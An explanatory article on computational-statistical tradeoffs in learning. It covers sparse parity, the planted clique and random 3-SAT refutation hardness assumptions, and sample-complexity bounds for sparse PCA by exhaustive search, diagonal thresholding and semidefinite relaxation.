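# How extra data can reduce computation in learning: sparse PCA, sparse halfspaces and the hardness assumptions behind the results

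## What does it mean to trade data for computing time?

A task in machine learning or statistics has a computational-statistical tradeoff when it needs few examples if computing time is unlimited, but many more if the computation has to be fast. In such a task, collecting more examples than the minimum can greatly reduce the computation needed to reach the answer. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, trace the idea to a 1989 paper by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth, who suspected "interesting general trade-offs" between the number of examples and the effort of finding a rule that fits them.

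The sample complexity of a task is the number of examples a learner needs to solve it to a stated accuracy, usually with a fixed probability of success, such as 90%. The information-theoretic limit is the smallest number of examples with which any method could succeed, however long it runs. Below that limit, the data do not determine the answer.

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient, or polynomial-time, if its running time stays below a fixed power of the size of its input. For example, an algorithm that takes d³ steps on d features is efficient, but one that takes 2^d steps is not. This standard is coarse. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, point out that some polynomial-time methods are impractical to run, and repeat an estimate that one such method would need about a petabyte of memory for 100 variables. An efficient learner must also return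 a prediction rule that can be applied in polynomial time. Otherwise it could return the raw data and leave the long search until someone wants a prediction.

Learning tasks often have a statistical-computational gap, a range of sample sizes above the information-theoretic limit where the task is solvable in principle but no efficient algorithm is known. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, divides problems into impossible, hard and easy regimes, where "easy" means only that a polynomial-time algorithm exists. Mathematicians can prove that a regime is impossible, or that it is easy by giving an algorithm, but the label "hard" is more provisional because a new algorithm could shrink the gap. Gaps tend to appear when the number of unknowns grows along with the number of examples, and are mostly absent in the classical statistical setting, where the number of unknowns stays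 fixed as the data grows.

### Five hidden bits out of a hundred

Suppose that each example is a string of 100 random bits with a label. The label is the parity of the bits at five fixed but unknown positions, meaning that it is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The labels contain no errors, and the task is to find the five positions. This is a noiseless sparse parity problem with d = 100 features and sparsity k = 5, where sparsity is the number of features that matter.

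There are 75,287,520 ways to choose 5 positions from 100. A wrong choice predicts the label of a random example correctly exactly half the time, because any two different parities disagree on half of all bit strings. Each example therefore eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates. Since 75 million is about 2^26.2, after 26 examples the expected number of wrong candidates left is about one, and after ten more it is about 1/900. No method could succeed with many fewer examples, because 20 labels can form only 2^20 patterns, about a million, so a learner with 20 examples can be right for at most 1.4% of the possible hidden sets. In general, for k positions out of d, on the order of k log d examples are enough, as Bhattacharyya, Gadekar and Rajgopal (2015) note in *On learning k-parities with and without noise*.

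The obvious way to use 36 examples is to test every candidate set against them. Most wrong candidates fail within the first two or three examples, so a laptop can test all 75 million in about a second, and a problem this small doesn't need a faster method. With 10 hidden positions out of 1,000, the information-theoretic limit rises only to about 78 examples, but the number of candidates rises to 2.6 × 10²³. A machine testing a billion candidates per second would need about eight million years.

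A faster search splits the hidden set in two. Each position has a column of values, one from each example. The label column is the sum, modulo 2, of five of these columns, so some pair of columns must have the same sum as the label column plus some triple. The search therefore tabulates the sums of the 4,950 pairs, then adds the label column to each of the 161,700 triples and looks up the result. The fastest method that Bhattacharyya and colleagues knew for so few examples takes roughly as many steps as there are ways to choose k/2 positions from d. For 10 positions out of 1,000, that is still about eight trillion steps.

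With somewhat more than 100 examples, the search becomes unnecessary. Let x₁ be 1 if the first position belongs to the hidden set and 0 if it does not, and likewise for the other positions. An example with bits a₁, …, a₁₀₀ and label y then gives a linear equation:

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₁₀₀x₁₀₀ = y (mod 2).

Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method of adding equations together to cancel unknowns, solves 100 equations in 100 unknowns in about a million single-bit steps. Random equations sometimes repeat information that the others already contain, so exactly 100 are usually too few. *Achieving the Capacity of a DNA Storage Channel with Linear Coding Schemes* (2021) shows that a large square matrix of random bits has full rank, which a unique solution requires, with probability only about 0.289. With ten extra equations, the chance of failing to determine all 100 unknowns falls to at most 1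 in 1,024, by a lemma in *LRPC codes with multiple syndromes* (2022), a cryptography paper. The larger problem, with 1,000 positions, needs about 1,010 examples and a billion single-bit steps, which run in a second or less.

Elimination doesn't use the fact that the hidden set is small, so it fails on 36 examples. A system of 36 equations in 100 unknowns has at least 2^64 solutions, and the one elimination returns will almost certainly be wrong and involve many positions. *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms*, by Klivans and Servedio, uses some of the sparsity. Its method picks a random subset of about d^(1−1/k) positions, runs elimination on those alone, and repeats with new subsets until one contains the whole hidden set. With 5 hidden positions out of 100, each subset has 40 positions, and about one in 114 contains the hidden set. Sixty examples are plenty to detect the failures,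 because 60 equations in 40 unknowns almost never have a solution by accident. The method therefore works with 60 examples and a hundred or so small eliminations. The saving in examples shrinks as k grows. With 10 hidden positions out of 1,000, the method needs more than 500 examples, against an information-theoretic limit of about 78.

The linear algebra depends on perfect labels. Elimination adds equations, so it also adds their errors. If each label is wrong with probability 1/4, the sum of ten labels is wrong with probability 0.4995, which is nearly a coin flip. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman describe this breakdown in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, and efficient learning of parities from noisy labels was still unresolved in *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024).

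The parity example gives a slow method that needs few examples and a fast method that needs many, but it does not rule out a fast method that needs few. Both Bhattacharyya and colleagues and *On the hardness of learning sparse parities* (2015) say it is an open problem whether such a method exists. Also, if k stays at 5 while d grows, even exhaustive search takes only about d⁵ steps, which is polynomial, so a gap in the formal sense can open only if k grows too.

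### Why more input can mean less work

In most computing, a larger input takes longer to process. Sorting two million names takes longer than sorting one million, because the program has to handle every name. A learning algorithm only has to find a good rule, so it can ignore any data it doesn't need, as Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2013) observe in *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors*. The time needed to reach a given accuracy therefore cannot increase when more examples become available.

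Extra data saves time when it makes a faster, cruder method accurate enough. In the parity problem, elimination ignores the fact that only five positions matter, and about 70 additional examples make up for that. Chandrasekaran and Jordan (2012), in *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs via Convex Relaxation*, call this strategy "algorithm weakening". As data accumulate, the statistician switches to simpler procedures that still reach the desired accuracy. Past some sample size, further examples save no time even with the fastest method, and discarding them is quicker than reading them. Chandrasekaran and Jordan say they compare upper bounds on running time, so their results, like the parity example, leave open whether an undiscovered fast algorithm could work with the smaller sample.

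### What a tradeoff theorem has to contain

To prove that a task really has a tradeoff, one needs three things:

- **An information-theoretic upper bound.** Some learner, possibly a hopelessly slow one, succeeds with a small number of examples.
- **A lower bound for every efficient algorithm.** No polynomial-time learner succeeds with that small number.
- **An efficient algorithm for larger samples.** Some polynomial-time learner succeeds once it has enough examples.

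The main theorem of Blanc and colleagues has this form. Without the slow learner, the task might be hard only because the small sample contains too little information. Without the efficient algorithm for larger samples, the task might be intractable at every sample size, as some tasks are under standard assumptions. The parity example has a slow learner for small samples and a fast one for large samples, but it lacks the lower bound.

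The lower bound is by far the hardest to establish, because it must hold for every efficient algorithm, including those nobody has thought of yet. Wein explains that an outright proof is out of reach for now, since it would settle whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve, and NP is the class whose solutions they can check. Researchers therefore prove conditional lower bounds. They assume that a well-studied problem A is hard and then construct a reduction, a fast procedure that turns instances of A into instances of a new problem B so that a fast solver for B would also solve A. If A is hard, B must be hard too. A reduction from B to A would show only that B is no harder than A.

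To show a tradeoff, the reduction has to build a data set from an instance of A, and the size of that data set determines which learners the argument rules out. If the instance yields only enough material for n examples, the argument rules out fast learners that use n examples, but not those that use more. This is how a task can be provably hard (given the assumption) at one sample size and easy at another.

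Choosing problem A is also difficult because the familiar hardness results in computer science concern the worst case. A problem is NP-hard if an algorithm that solved every instance of it quickly would yield fast algorithms for everything in NP, which leaves open the possibility that nearly all instances are easy. For example, finding the largest clique in a graph (the largest group of vertices that are all connected to one another) is NP-hard, yet Wein notes that fast algorithms can find a sufficiently large clique planted in a random graph. Statistical data are random, so a learner only has to handle typical data sets, and worst-case hardness does not directly rule out a fast learner. Berthet and Rigollet (2013) make this point in *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*. The quantity they want to compute is NP-hard even to approximate for arbitrary matrices, but their matrix comes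 from random data. Reductions to learning problems therefore usually begin from average-case hardness, the assumption that a problem is hard on typical random inputs. This assumption is stronger than worst-case hardness, and therefore riskier.

### The two results of 2013

Daniely and colleagues ask whether there is any learning task in which data "beyond the information theoretic barrier" can provably speed up computation. Earlier positive answers relied on cryptography and concerned artificial tasks built for the purpose. Two papers in 2013 gave conditional answers for more natural problems.

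Berthet and Rigollet studied sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) as the problem of detecting whether the variance of d-dimensional data is higher by θ along some direction that involves only k of the features. About k log d/θ² examples are enough for an exhaustive search, and about k² log d/θ² are enough for a fast test. Assuming that no fast algorithm can detect certain planted cliques in random graphs, they proved that no fast test can succeed with substantially fewer than k²/θ² examples, for a range of values of d, k and the number of examples n.

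Daniely and colleagues studied halfspaces, rules that compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, on examples with d features, at most three of them non-zero. With unlimited computing time, about d/ε² examples are enough to come within ε of the error rate of the best such rule. An efficient algorithm can do the same with about d²/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors. They proved that no efficient algorithm can succeed with only a constant multiple of d/ε² examples, assuming that no efficient algorithm can certify that typical random formulas of the logic problem 3-SAT are far from satisfiable.

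## Which two problems are assumed to be hard?

For both planted clique and refuting random 3-SAT formulas, exhaustive search works over a wide range of parameters where every known fast algorithm fails.

### Planted clique

Planted clique is the problem of deciding whether a graph on N vertices is purely random or has had a clique added to it. In a purely random graph, each pair of vertices is joined by an edge independently with probability 1/2. A planted graph starts the same way, but then gains every missing edge among κ chosen vertices, so that they form a clique. A test can fail by reporting a planted clique in a purely random graph (a false alarm) or by overlooking a planted one (a miss). Berthet and Rigollet judge a test by the larger of these two error probabilities, so guessing at random scores 1/2.

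Random graphs contain some cliques by accident, and a planted clique stands out only if it is larger than those. A set of κ vertices has κ(κ−1)/2 pairs, and the coins join all of them with probability 2^(−κ(κ−1)/2). Since there are at most N^κ/κ! such sets, the expected number of accidental cliques of size κ is at most

(N · 2^(−(κ−1)/2))^κ / κ!.

The quantity in brackets drops below 1 once κ exceeds 2 log₂ N + 1, so accidental cliques larger than that are extremely unlikely. For large N, the biggest accidental clique has close to 2 log₂ N vertices, as Kunisky and Mao (2026) recall in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*. For moderate N it is somewhat smaller. When N = 10,000, for example, 2 log₂ N is about 26.6, but the expected number of cliques is about 12 for 21 vertices and about 0.0025 for 22 vertices.

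An exhaustive search can therefore detect any planted clique larger than 2 log₂ N by looking for a clique just above that size. In a graph of 10,000 vertices, it would have to check about 10⁸⁰ sets of 27 vertices. In general, the number of sets is roughly N^(2 log₂ N), which is far below 2^N but not polynomial, because the exponent grows with N.

Fast tests need a much larger clique. The simplest fast test counts edges. A random graph has about N²/4 of them, with a standard deviation of about 0.35N, and planting a clique of size κ adds about κ²/4. With N = 10,000, the standard deviation is about 3,500. A clique of 300 adds about 22,400 edges, more than six standard deviations, but a clique of 50 adds only about 600, far less than one. The test starts to work when κ is of order √N, which is 100 here. Finding the members of the clique by counting each vertex's neighbours requires a slightly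 larger κ, of order √(N log N), because the ordinary vertex with the most neighbours exceeds the average by about that amount.

Eigenvalues give a sharper test. Write the graph as a symmetric N × N matrix W, with 1 for each joined pair, −1 for each pair without an edge, and 0 on the diagonal. For every vector v of length 1, the number vᵀWv is at most the largest eigenvalue of W, and some v attains it. In a purely random graph the entries of W have random signs, so the terms of vᵀWv mostly cancel, and even the most favourable v reaches only about 2√N. Now suppose that the graph contains a clique of size κ, and let v equal 1/√κ on the clique and 0 elsewhere. All κ(κ−1) entries of W inside the clique are 1, so

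vᵀWv = κ(κ−1)/κ = κ − 1.

The largest eigenvalue must then be at least κ − 1. With N = 10,000, a random graph has a largest eigenvalue of about 200, while a graph with a planted clique of 300 has one of at least 299. The argument works whenever κ is well above 2√N, and according to Kunisky and Mao, a more exact calculation lowers this threshold to √N.

The same separation appears in the more common matrix that has 0 instead of −1 for a missing edge. By the bounds in Feige's *Finding a semi-randomly hidden clique* (2021), this matrix has, for a random graph, one eigenvalue of about N/2, which reflects the graph's average density, and all the others are at most a constant times √N in size. A large clique raises the second eigenvalue. In *Finding a large hidden clique in a random graph*, Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov used the corresponding eigenvector to locate the clique.

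Alon and colleagues extended their algorithm to κ = c√N for any fixed c > 0 by guessing part of the clique. The extended algorithm tries every set of s vertices and, for each set, keeps only the vertices joined to all s. If the s vertices belong to the clique, the rest of the clique remains, along with only about N/2^s of the other vertices. Each correctly guessed vertex therefore roughly halves N and barely changes κ, so the ratio κ/√N grows by a factor of about √2. Trying every set multiplies the running time by at most N^s, which is polynomial for fixed s. If κ = N^c with c below 1/2, however, s has to be about (1 − 2c) log₂ N, and the running time is no longer polynomial.

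Kunisky and Mao have the best known trade-off between running time and clique size. Their randomised algorithms find cliques of 0.61√N vertices in about N² steps, cliques of 0.33√N in about N^2.37, and cliques of 0.076√N in about N^4.2. These algorithms lower the exponents but still need cliques whose size is a constant multiple of √N. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for cliques that shrink relative to √N as the graph grows.

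The hypothesis of Berthet and Rigollet covers the cliques that are smaller by a power of N. Fix any two numbers a < b between 0 and 1. Then for every randomised polynomial-time test there is a graph size N₀ such that

max{P₀(the test reports a clique), P₁(the test reports none)} ≥ 1.2δ

for all N ≥ N₀ and all κ with N^(a/2) < κ < N^(b/2). Here P₀ is the probability for a purely random graph and P₁ the probability for a graph with a planted clique. Since a/2 and b/2 both lie strictly below 1/2, the hypothesis concerns cliques of size N^c with c below 1/2. The size N₀ may depend on the test because exhaustive search is affordable on small graphs.

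Berthet and Rigollet tolerate an error of δ in a test for sparse PCA, where δ can be any fixed value below 1/3. The hypothesis is that every fast test has a false-alarm or miss probability of at least 1.2δ, which is 6% when δ = 5%. They remark that any constant up to nearly 1/2 could replace 1.2δ, but a smaller number makes the assumption weaker and so safer. They also allow the clique to sit on arbitrary vertices instead of random ones. This makes no difference to a randomised test, which can shuffle the vertices first.

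### Random 3-SAT formulas

A 3-SAT formula, also called a 3CNF formula, is a list of clauses over d variables that can each be true or false. Each clause contains three literals, which are variables or their negations, and the clause holds if at least one of the three is true. For example, the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" fails in only one of the eight possible settings, when x₁ is false, x₂ is true and x₃ is false. The value of a formula is the largest fraction of its clauses that a single assignment of the variables can satisfy, and the formula is satisfiable if its value is 1. A random formula of density β has βd clauses, drawn independently and uniformly from all possible clauses.

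Almost all random formulas are unsatisfiable at high enough density. A fixed assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so it satisfies all βd clauses with probability (7/8)^(βd). There are 2^d assignments, so the expected number of satisfying ones is (2 · (7/8)^β)^d, which tends to zero as d grows if β is above 5.2. With 100 variables and 600 clauses, the expected number is about 0.00002. The change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable happens at a somewhat lower density, between 3.52 and 4.6 according to bounds quoted in *Easily refutable subformulas of large random 3CNF formulas* (Feige and Ofek, 2007).

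As the density grows further, the value falls towards 7/8. It cannot go lower, because in any formula, assignments satisfy 7/8 of the clauses on average. By a similar counting argument, 555 clauses per variable are enough to make it very unlikely that any assignment satisfies 90% of the clauses in a large random formula.

These calculations apply to random formulas in bulk and prove nothing about the particular formula in front of us. Refutation is the task of supplying such a proof. In the definition of Daniely and colleagues, an efficient algorithm ε-refutes random formulas of density β if it answers "typical" or "exceptional" to each formula and meets two conditions:

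- Soundness: on every formula with value at least 1 − ε, it answers "exceptional" with probability at least 3/4 over its own coin tosses.
- Completeness: on a random formula, it answers "typical" with a probability that tends to 1 as d grows.

Running the algorithm repeatedly raises the 3/4 probability to 1 − 2^(−d). A "typical" answer is then practically a proof that no assignment satisfies a fraction 1 − ε of the clauses. The guarantee is one-sided, since an algorithm may answer "exceptional" on an unsatisfiable formula that it cannot handle. An algorithm that always answers "typical" would be right about nearly every random formula, but it fails the soundness condition, which covers every nearly satisfiable formula, including those an adversary has built to look random.

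When ε = 0, the algorithm only has to rule out perfect satisfiability. When ε is a positive constant, it also has to rule out assignments that violate a few clauses. *Strongly Refuting Random CSPs Below the Spectral Threshold* (Raghavendra, Rao and Schramm, 2016) calls this strong refutation, and it can be much harder. If each clause were a parity equation in three variables, refutation with ε = 0 would be easy, because Gaussian elimination would detect an inconsistent system. Elimination doesn't work for strong refutation, for the same reason that it fails on parities with noisy labels.

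### Why more clauses make refutation easier

An algorithm that refutes sparse formulas can also refute dense ones. As Feige, Kim and Ofek observe in *Witnesses for non-satisfiability of dense random 3CNF formulas*, it can run on just the first part of the dense formula, because a formula is unsatisfiable if any part of it is. For ε-refutation, the part should be a random selection of the clauses, so that an assignment that nearly satisfies the whole formula also nearly satisfies the part, with a slightly different ε.

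Extra clauses also make contradictions easier to find. Feige and Ofek illustrate this with formulas of d² clauses. Take one variable x, which occurs in about 3d of the clauses, and suppose it is true. About half of these clauses contain x itself and are satisfied. The other half, about 3d/2 clauses, contain "not x" and shrink to two literals each. A random formula with 3d/2 two-literal clauses is almost surely unsatisfiable, and a fast algorithm can verify this because satisfiability is easy to decide for two-literal clauses. The same happens if x is false, so the formula has no satisfying assignment.

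Eigenvalue methods, which Goerdt and Krivelevich introduced to the problem, need far fewer clauses. Before Feige and Ofek's paper, these methods could refute random formulas with d^1.5 clauses times a power of log d. Feige and Ofek removed the logarithmic factor, so for ε = 0, cd^1.5 clauses are enough if the constant c is large enough. Their method converts three-literal clauses into equations between two literals, on which eigenvalue methods work well.

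First they show that a satisfying assignment would have to make one or three literals true in nearly every clause, and hardly ever two. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the fractions of clauses with one, two and three true literals under such an assignment. In a random formula, each variable occurs about equally often with and without negation, so every assignment makes about half of all the literals true, an average of 3/2 per clause:

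p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ ≈ 3/2.

An eigenvalue computation also shows that no assignment gives much more than 3/4 of the clauses a mixture of true and false literals, so p₃ is at least about 1/4. Subtracting p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 1 from the equation leaves p₂ + 2p₃ ≈ 1/2, so p₂ must be close to zero. The algorithm checks both the equation and the 3/4 bound for the given formula, so the conclusion does not depend on the formula being random. Nearly every clause therefore has an odd number of true literals and acts as a parity equation.

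The algorithm then looks for pairs of clauses that share both their second and third literals. Adding the two parity equations cancels the shared literals and leaves an equation setting the two first literals equal. There are about 4d² possible combinations of second and third literal, so cd^1.5 clauses contain about c²d/8 matching pairs. The power 1.5 makes the number of pairs proportional to d. With d^1.4 clauses there would be only about d^0.8/8 pairs, too few to involve more than a small share of the variables.

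This leaves M random equations between pairs of variables, with M a large multiple of d. Feige and Ofek treat them as a question about dividing a graph into two sides, but the argument is easier to follow with matrices, as in the survey *New Spectral Algorithms for Refuting Smoothed k-SAT*. With true and false represented by 1 and −1, each equation has the form xᵢxⱼ = ±1. A d × d matrix A holds its right-hand side in row i, column j and in row j, column i. For any assignment x, the number of equations that hold minus the number that fail is ½xᵀAx. Since x has squared length d, this difference is at most d/2 times the largest eigenvalue of A. For random equations that eigenvalue is of order √(M/d), once the algorithm has set aside the few variables that occur unusually often. The difference is then at most of order √(Md), a small fraction of M, so no assignment satisfies much more than half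 of the equations. A satisfying assignment of the original formula would satisfy nearly all of them, so none exists.

The method is practical. Feige and Ofek's program refuted a random formula with 50,000 variables and 27,335,932 clauses, about 547 per variable. A random formula with that many variables is almost surely unsatisfiable with fewer than a hundredth as many clauses.

Their algorithm does not give strong refutation, which requires slightly more clauses, d^1.5 times a power of log d. Coja-Oghlan and colleagues achieved strong refutation for 3-SAT in 2004, and Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer (2015), in *How to refute a random CSP*, extended it to every kind of constraint on a fixed number of variables. For 3-SAT, they certify that under every assignment the eight possible patterns of true and false literals occur about equally often among the clauses. Every assignment therefore satisfies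 about 7/8 of the clauses, which is the strongest bound possible. Checking parities is enough, because three bits are uniformly distributed exactly when the parity of every non-empty subset of them is balanced. The parity of all three requires the most clauses and accounts for the d^1.5.

The exponent of d has not changed since then. Chan and Xu (2026), in *Strong Refutation for Random Quantum 3-SAT at Constant Density*, still report that efficient strong refutation of ordinary 3-SAT needs about d^1.5 clauses, although they refute a quantum version with only a constant number of constraints per variable. Feige and colleagues showed that random formulas with fewer clauses, a large multiple of d^1.4, almost always have a proof of unsatisfiability that a computer can check in polynomial time, but they did not know how to find it in polynomial time.

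### Feige's hypothesis and its stronger relatives

Feige proposed in 2002 that no efficient algorithm can refute random formulas at constant density. Specifically, for every ε > 0 there is a density β₀ such that, for every integer β above β₀, no efficient algorithm ε-refutes random formulas with βd clauses. He wanted to show that several optimisation problems, such as cutting a graph into two equal halves with as few edges between them as possible, cannot be approximated arbitrarily well. The hypothesis covers every positive ε, however small, but not ε = 0, so even proving that no assignment satisfies 99.99% of the clauses should be infeasible. It also covers every large constant density, so refutation should remain infeasible with a million clauses per variable if d is large enough.

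Daniely and colleagues also consider a stronger family of assumptions, one for each number μ, in which the formulas have βd^μ clauses per variable, or βd^(1+μ) in total. Setting μ = 0 gives Feige's hypothesis. The assumption becomes stronger as μ grows, because an algorithm for sparse formulas would also work on denser ones. Daniely and colleagues left open every value up to and including μ = 1/2. The algorithm of Allen and colleagues disproves the assumption for any μ above 1/2. At μ = 1/2, the number of clauses is within logarithmic factors of what known algorithms need, so in practice the family is useful only for μ below 1/2.

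All of these hypotheses concern polynomial time. In October 2026, a new algorithm for 3-SAT disproved the exponential time hypothesis, as described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. The algorithm does not contradict the hypotheses here because it still takes far longer than polynomial time.

### Detecting a structure and certifying its absence

A planted-clique test distinguishes between two known distributions and may fail on rare graphs. A refutation algorithm may also fail on rare random formulas, but it must not certify any nearly satisfiable formula.

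Edge counting detects a planted clique of 300 among 10,000 vertices, but a normal count does not prove that a graph has no such clique, because someone could plant one and keep the count normal by deleting 22,400 edges elsewhere. The eigenvalue test does provide a proof, because a clique of size κ makes the largest eigenvalue of W at least κ − 1, whatever the rest of the graph looks like. If the largest eigenvalue is 200, the graph cannot contain a clique of more than 201 vertices. This bound is very loose for a typical random graph, whose largest clique has about 21 vertices.

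Certifying is at least as hard as detecting, because an algorithm that refutes random formulas can also tell them apart from formulas built around a hidden satisfying assignment. It answers "typical" to the random formulas and "exceptional" to the others. A fast detector need not yield a refutation algorithm, and Allen and colleagues warn against confusing the two tasks. The assumption that refutation is hard is therefore weaker than the assumption that the corresponding detection problem is hard. This does not make Feige's hypothesis safer than the planted clique hypothesis, because the two concern different objects, formulas and graphs.

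Each task suits the learning problem that the 2013 papers pair it with. Sparse PCA, as Berthet and Rigollet pose it, is itself a detection problem. An agnostic learner of halfspaces must succeed on every distribution of examples, including one an adversary builds from a nearly satisfiable formula, and refutation requires this kind of guarantee.

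## How much data does sparse PCA need?

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a data set varies most. Suppose that each example x lists d measurements with mean zero, such as the activity of d genes in one patient. A direction is a list v of d weights whose squares add up to 1, and it gives each example a score vᵀx, the weighted sum of its measurements. The variance of these scores over n examples is vᵀΣ̂v, where

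Σ̂ = (x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ)/n

is the sample covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries are the sample variances of single features, and its other entries measure how pairs of features vary together. The direction with the largest variance is the eigenvector of Σ̂ with the largest eigenvalue, which a computer can find quickly.

PCA becomes unreliable when d is not small compared with n, because with so many directions, some have high sample variance by chance. If the data are pure noise with variance 1 in every direction, the largest eigenvalue of Σ̂ is close to (1 + √(d/n))². With as many examples as features, ordinary PCA finds a direction with sample variance of about 4, although the true variance is 1.

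Sparse PCA assumes that the direction of interest involves only k of the d features, which reduces the number of candidate directions and makes the result easier to interpret. Iakovidis and Pensia (2026), in *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation*, mention uses in genomics, neuroimaging and the analysis of large text collections.

### The spiked covariance model

Statisticians usually study sparse PCA in the spiked covariance model, where the data are Gaussian with covariance matrix I + θvvᵀ and at most k of the weights in v are non-zero. The variance is 1 + θ along v and 1 in every perpendicular direction.

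The spike can be almost invisible in any single feature. Suppose θ = 0.5 and v spreads its weight evenly over k = 50 features, so each weight is ±1/√50. Each of these features then has variance 1 + θ/k = 1.01, and any two of them have a correlation of about ±0.01. The variance reaches 1.5 only when all 50 features are combined using the weights in v.

The detection problem is to decide whether n examples come from pure noise or from a spiked distribution with unknown v. A test succeeds if its false-alarm and miss probabilities are both at most δ, whichever sparse v is present. In *Optimal detection of sparse principal components in high dimension*, Berthet and Rigollet (2012) worked out how large θ must be for a test to succeed on Gaussian data. Their 2013 paper extends the bounds to other distributions whose sample variances concentrate similarly.

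### What exhaustive search achieves

The exhaustive test computes the largest eigenvalue of the k × k block of Σ̂ corresponding to each set of k features. The maximum over all sets, called the k-sparse eigenvalue, is the largest sample variance along any k-sparse direction. The test reports a spike if this eigenvalue is far enough above 1.

If there is a spike, v is one of the directions in the search, so the k-sparse eigenvalue is at least about 1 + θ, with an error of order 1/√n. In pure noise, the sample variance along any fixed direction exceeds 1 by more than 2√(t/n) + 2t/n with probability at most e^(−t). The search covers at most (ed/k)^k sets of features. Within each set, 9^k well-spread directions are enough to control all the others, up to a factor of 2. The total probability of a large accidental variance is therefore at most

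(9ed/k)^k · e^(−t),

which is small once t is somewhat larger than k log(9ed/k), with natural logarithms here and below. Noise alone therefore produces a k-sparse eigenvalue of at most 1 plus a term of order √(k log(d/k)/n), and the test works if θ is larger than that. With explicit constants, Berthet and Rigollet proved that it succeeds whenever

15 √(k log(6ed/(kδ))/n) < θ < 1.

As in the parity example, the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

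No test can do substantially better, however long it runs. For every ε > 0 there is a constant C such that, if

θ < √(k log(Cd/k² + 1)/n),

every test has a false-alarm or miss probability of at least 1/2 − ε. The proof places the spike on k features chosen at random, with equal weights. It then bounds the distance between the resulting data and pure noise by the average of exp(nθ²R/k), minus 1, where R is the number of features that two random sets of size k share. Two such sets share k²/d features on average, which is less than one when k is below √d. For θ below the bound, the average is at most e^C, which is close to 1 for small C, so the two kinds of data are nearly indistinguishable.

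The upper bound contains log(d/k) and the lower bound log(d/k²). Both are of order log d if k is at most d^0.49, as Berthet and Rigollet assume, so the smallest detectable θ is of order √(k log d/n). Solving for n gives an information-theoretic limit of order k log d/θ² examples. Estimating v to a fixed accuracy also takes about this many examples, according to the error rates quoted in *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (2019).

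### Diagonal thresholding

The simplest fast method, due to Johnstone and Lu, looks only at the variances of single features. Since the squared weights of v add up to 1 and at most k of them are non-zero, at least one is 1/k or more. Some feature therefore has a variance of at least 1 + θ/k. The sample variance of a pure noise feature has a standard deviation of √(2/n), and the largest of d such variances is about 1 + 2√(log d/n). The spike stands out if

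θ/k > 2√(log d/n), or n > 4k² log d/θ².

The factor k² appears because each feature contains only 1/k of the spike, and detecting a signal k times weaker takes k² times as many examples. Searching over single features adds only a factor of log d because the search is so small.

An evenly spread spike is the worst case for this method. If a single feature carries a fixed share of the total weight, its excess variance is of order θ rather than θ/k, and about (log d)/θ² examples are enough to detect that feature. *Sparse Principal Component Analysis with Energy Profile Dependent Sample Complexity* (2025) reports that recovering the whole direction then takes on the order of k log d examples. The gap between fast and slow methods therefore applies to spikes with weight spread over many features.

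### The semidefinite relaxation

Diagonal thresholding ignores the correlations between features. In 2007, d'Aspremont and colleagues proposed a method that uses them. It replaces the search over sparse directions with a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex optimisation problem over matrices.

The first step is to rewrite the search in terms of the matrix Z = vvᵀ. The variance vᵀΣ̂v equals Tr(Σ̂Z), the sum of the products of matching entries of Σ̂ and Z. The matrix Z has trace 1, it is positive semidefinite (uᵀZu is never negative), it has rank one, and at most k² of its entries are non-zero. The conditions on rank and on non-zero entries make the search hard. The SDP drops the rank condition. It also replaces the limit on non-zero entries with a limit on the sum of their absolute values, which is at most k for every k-sparse v by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

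maximise Tr(Σ̂Z) subject to Tr(Z) = 1, Σᵢⱼ|Zᵢⱼ| ≤ k, Z positive semidefinite.

Every k-sparse direction still satisfies these conditions, so the SDP value is at least the k-sparse eigenvalue. When the data contain a spike, this value is therefore at least about 1 + θ.

The SDP also allows many matrices that correspond to no sparse direction, so pure noise could push its value up too. To bound this effect, choose a number z and shrink every entry of Σ̂ towards zero by z, setting entries smaller than z to zero. Each entry changes by at most z, and the absolute entries of Z add up to at most k, so Tr(Σ̂Z) changes by at most kz. What remains is at most the largest eigenvalue of the shrunken matrix. Hence, for every z,

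SDP value ≤ λ_max(shrunken Σ̂) + kz.

In pure noise, all off-diagonal entries of Σ̂ are at most of order √(log d/n). With z of that size, they all become zero, which leaves a diagonal matrix with entries close to 1 or below. The SDP value is then at most 1 plus a term of order k√(log d/n), and the test detects any θ above that term. Berthet and Rigollet give the condition 23√(k² log(4d²/δ)/n) ≤ θ ≤ 1. The SDP therefore needs on the order of k² log d/θ² examples, the same as diagonal thresholding.

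Amini and Wainwright showed in 2009 that the SDP matches exhaustive search whenever its solution has rank one, so for a time it seemed possible that the SDP did much better than this. *Do semidefinite relaxations solve sparse PCA up to the information limit?* (2013) then proved that the standard SDP cannot recover the spike when n is of order k² or smaller.

The SDP has the advantage of tolerating departures from the model. For any data, its value is an upper bound on the variance along every k-sparse direction, so it is a certificate in the same sense as the eigenvalue bound on cliques. In *Sparse PCA*, d'Orsi, Kothari and colleagues (2020) showed that the SDP still works when an adversary changes every entry of the data by at most order θ/√k (for θ below 1), whereas much smaller changes can defeat the thresholding methods.

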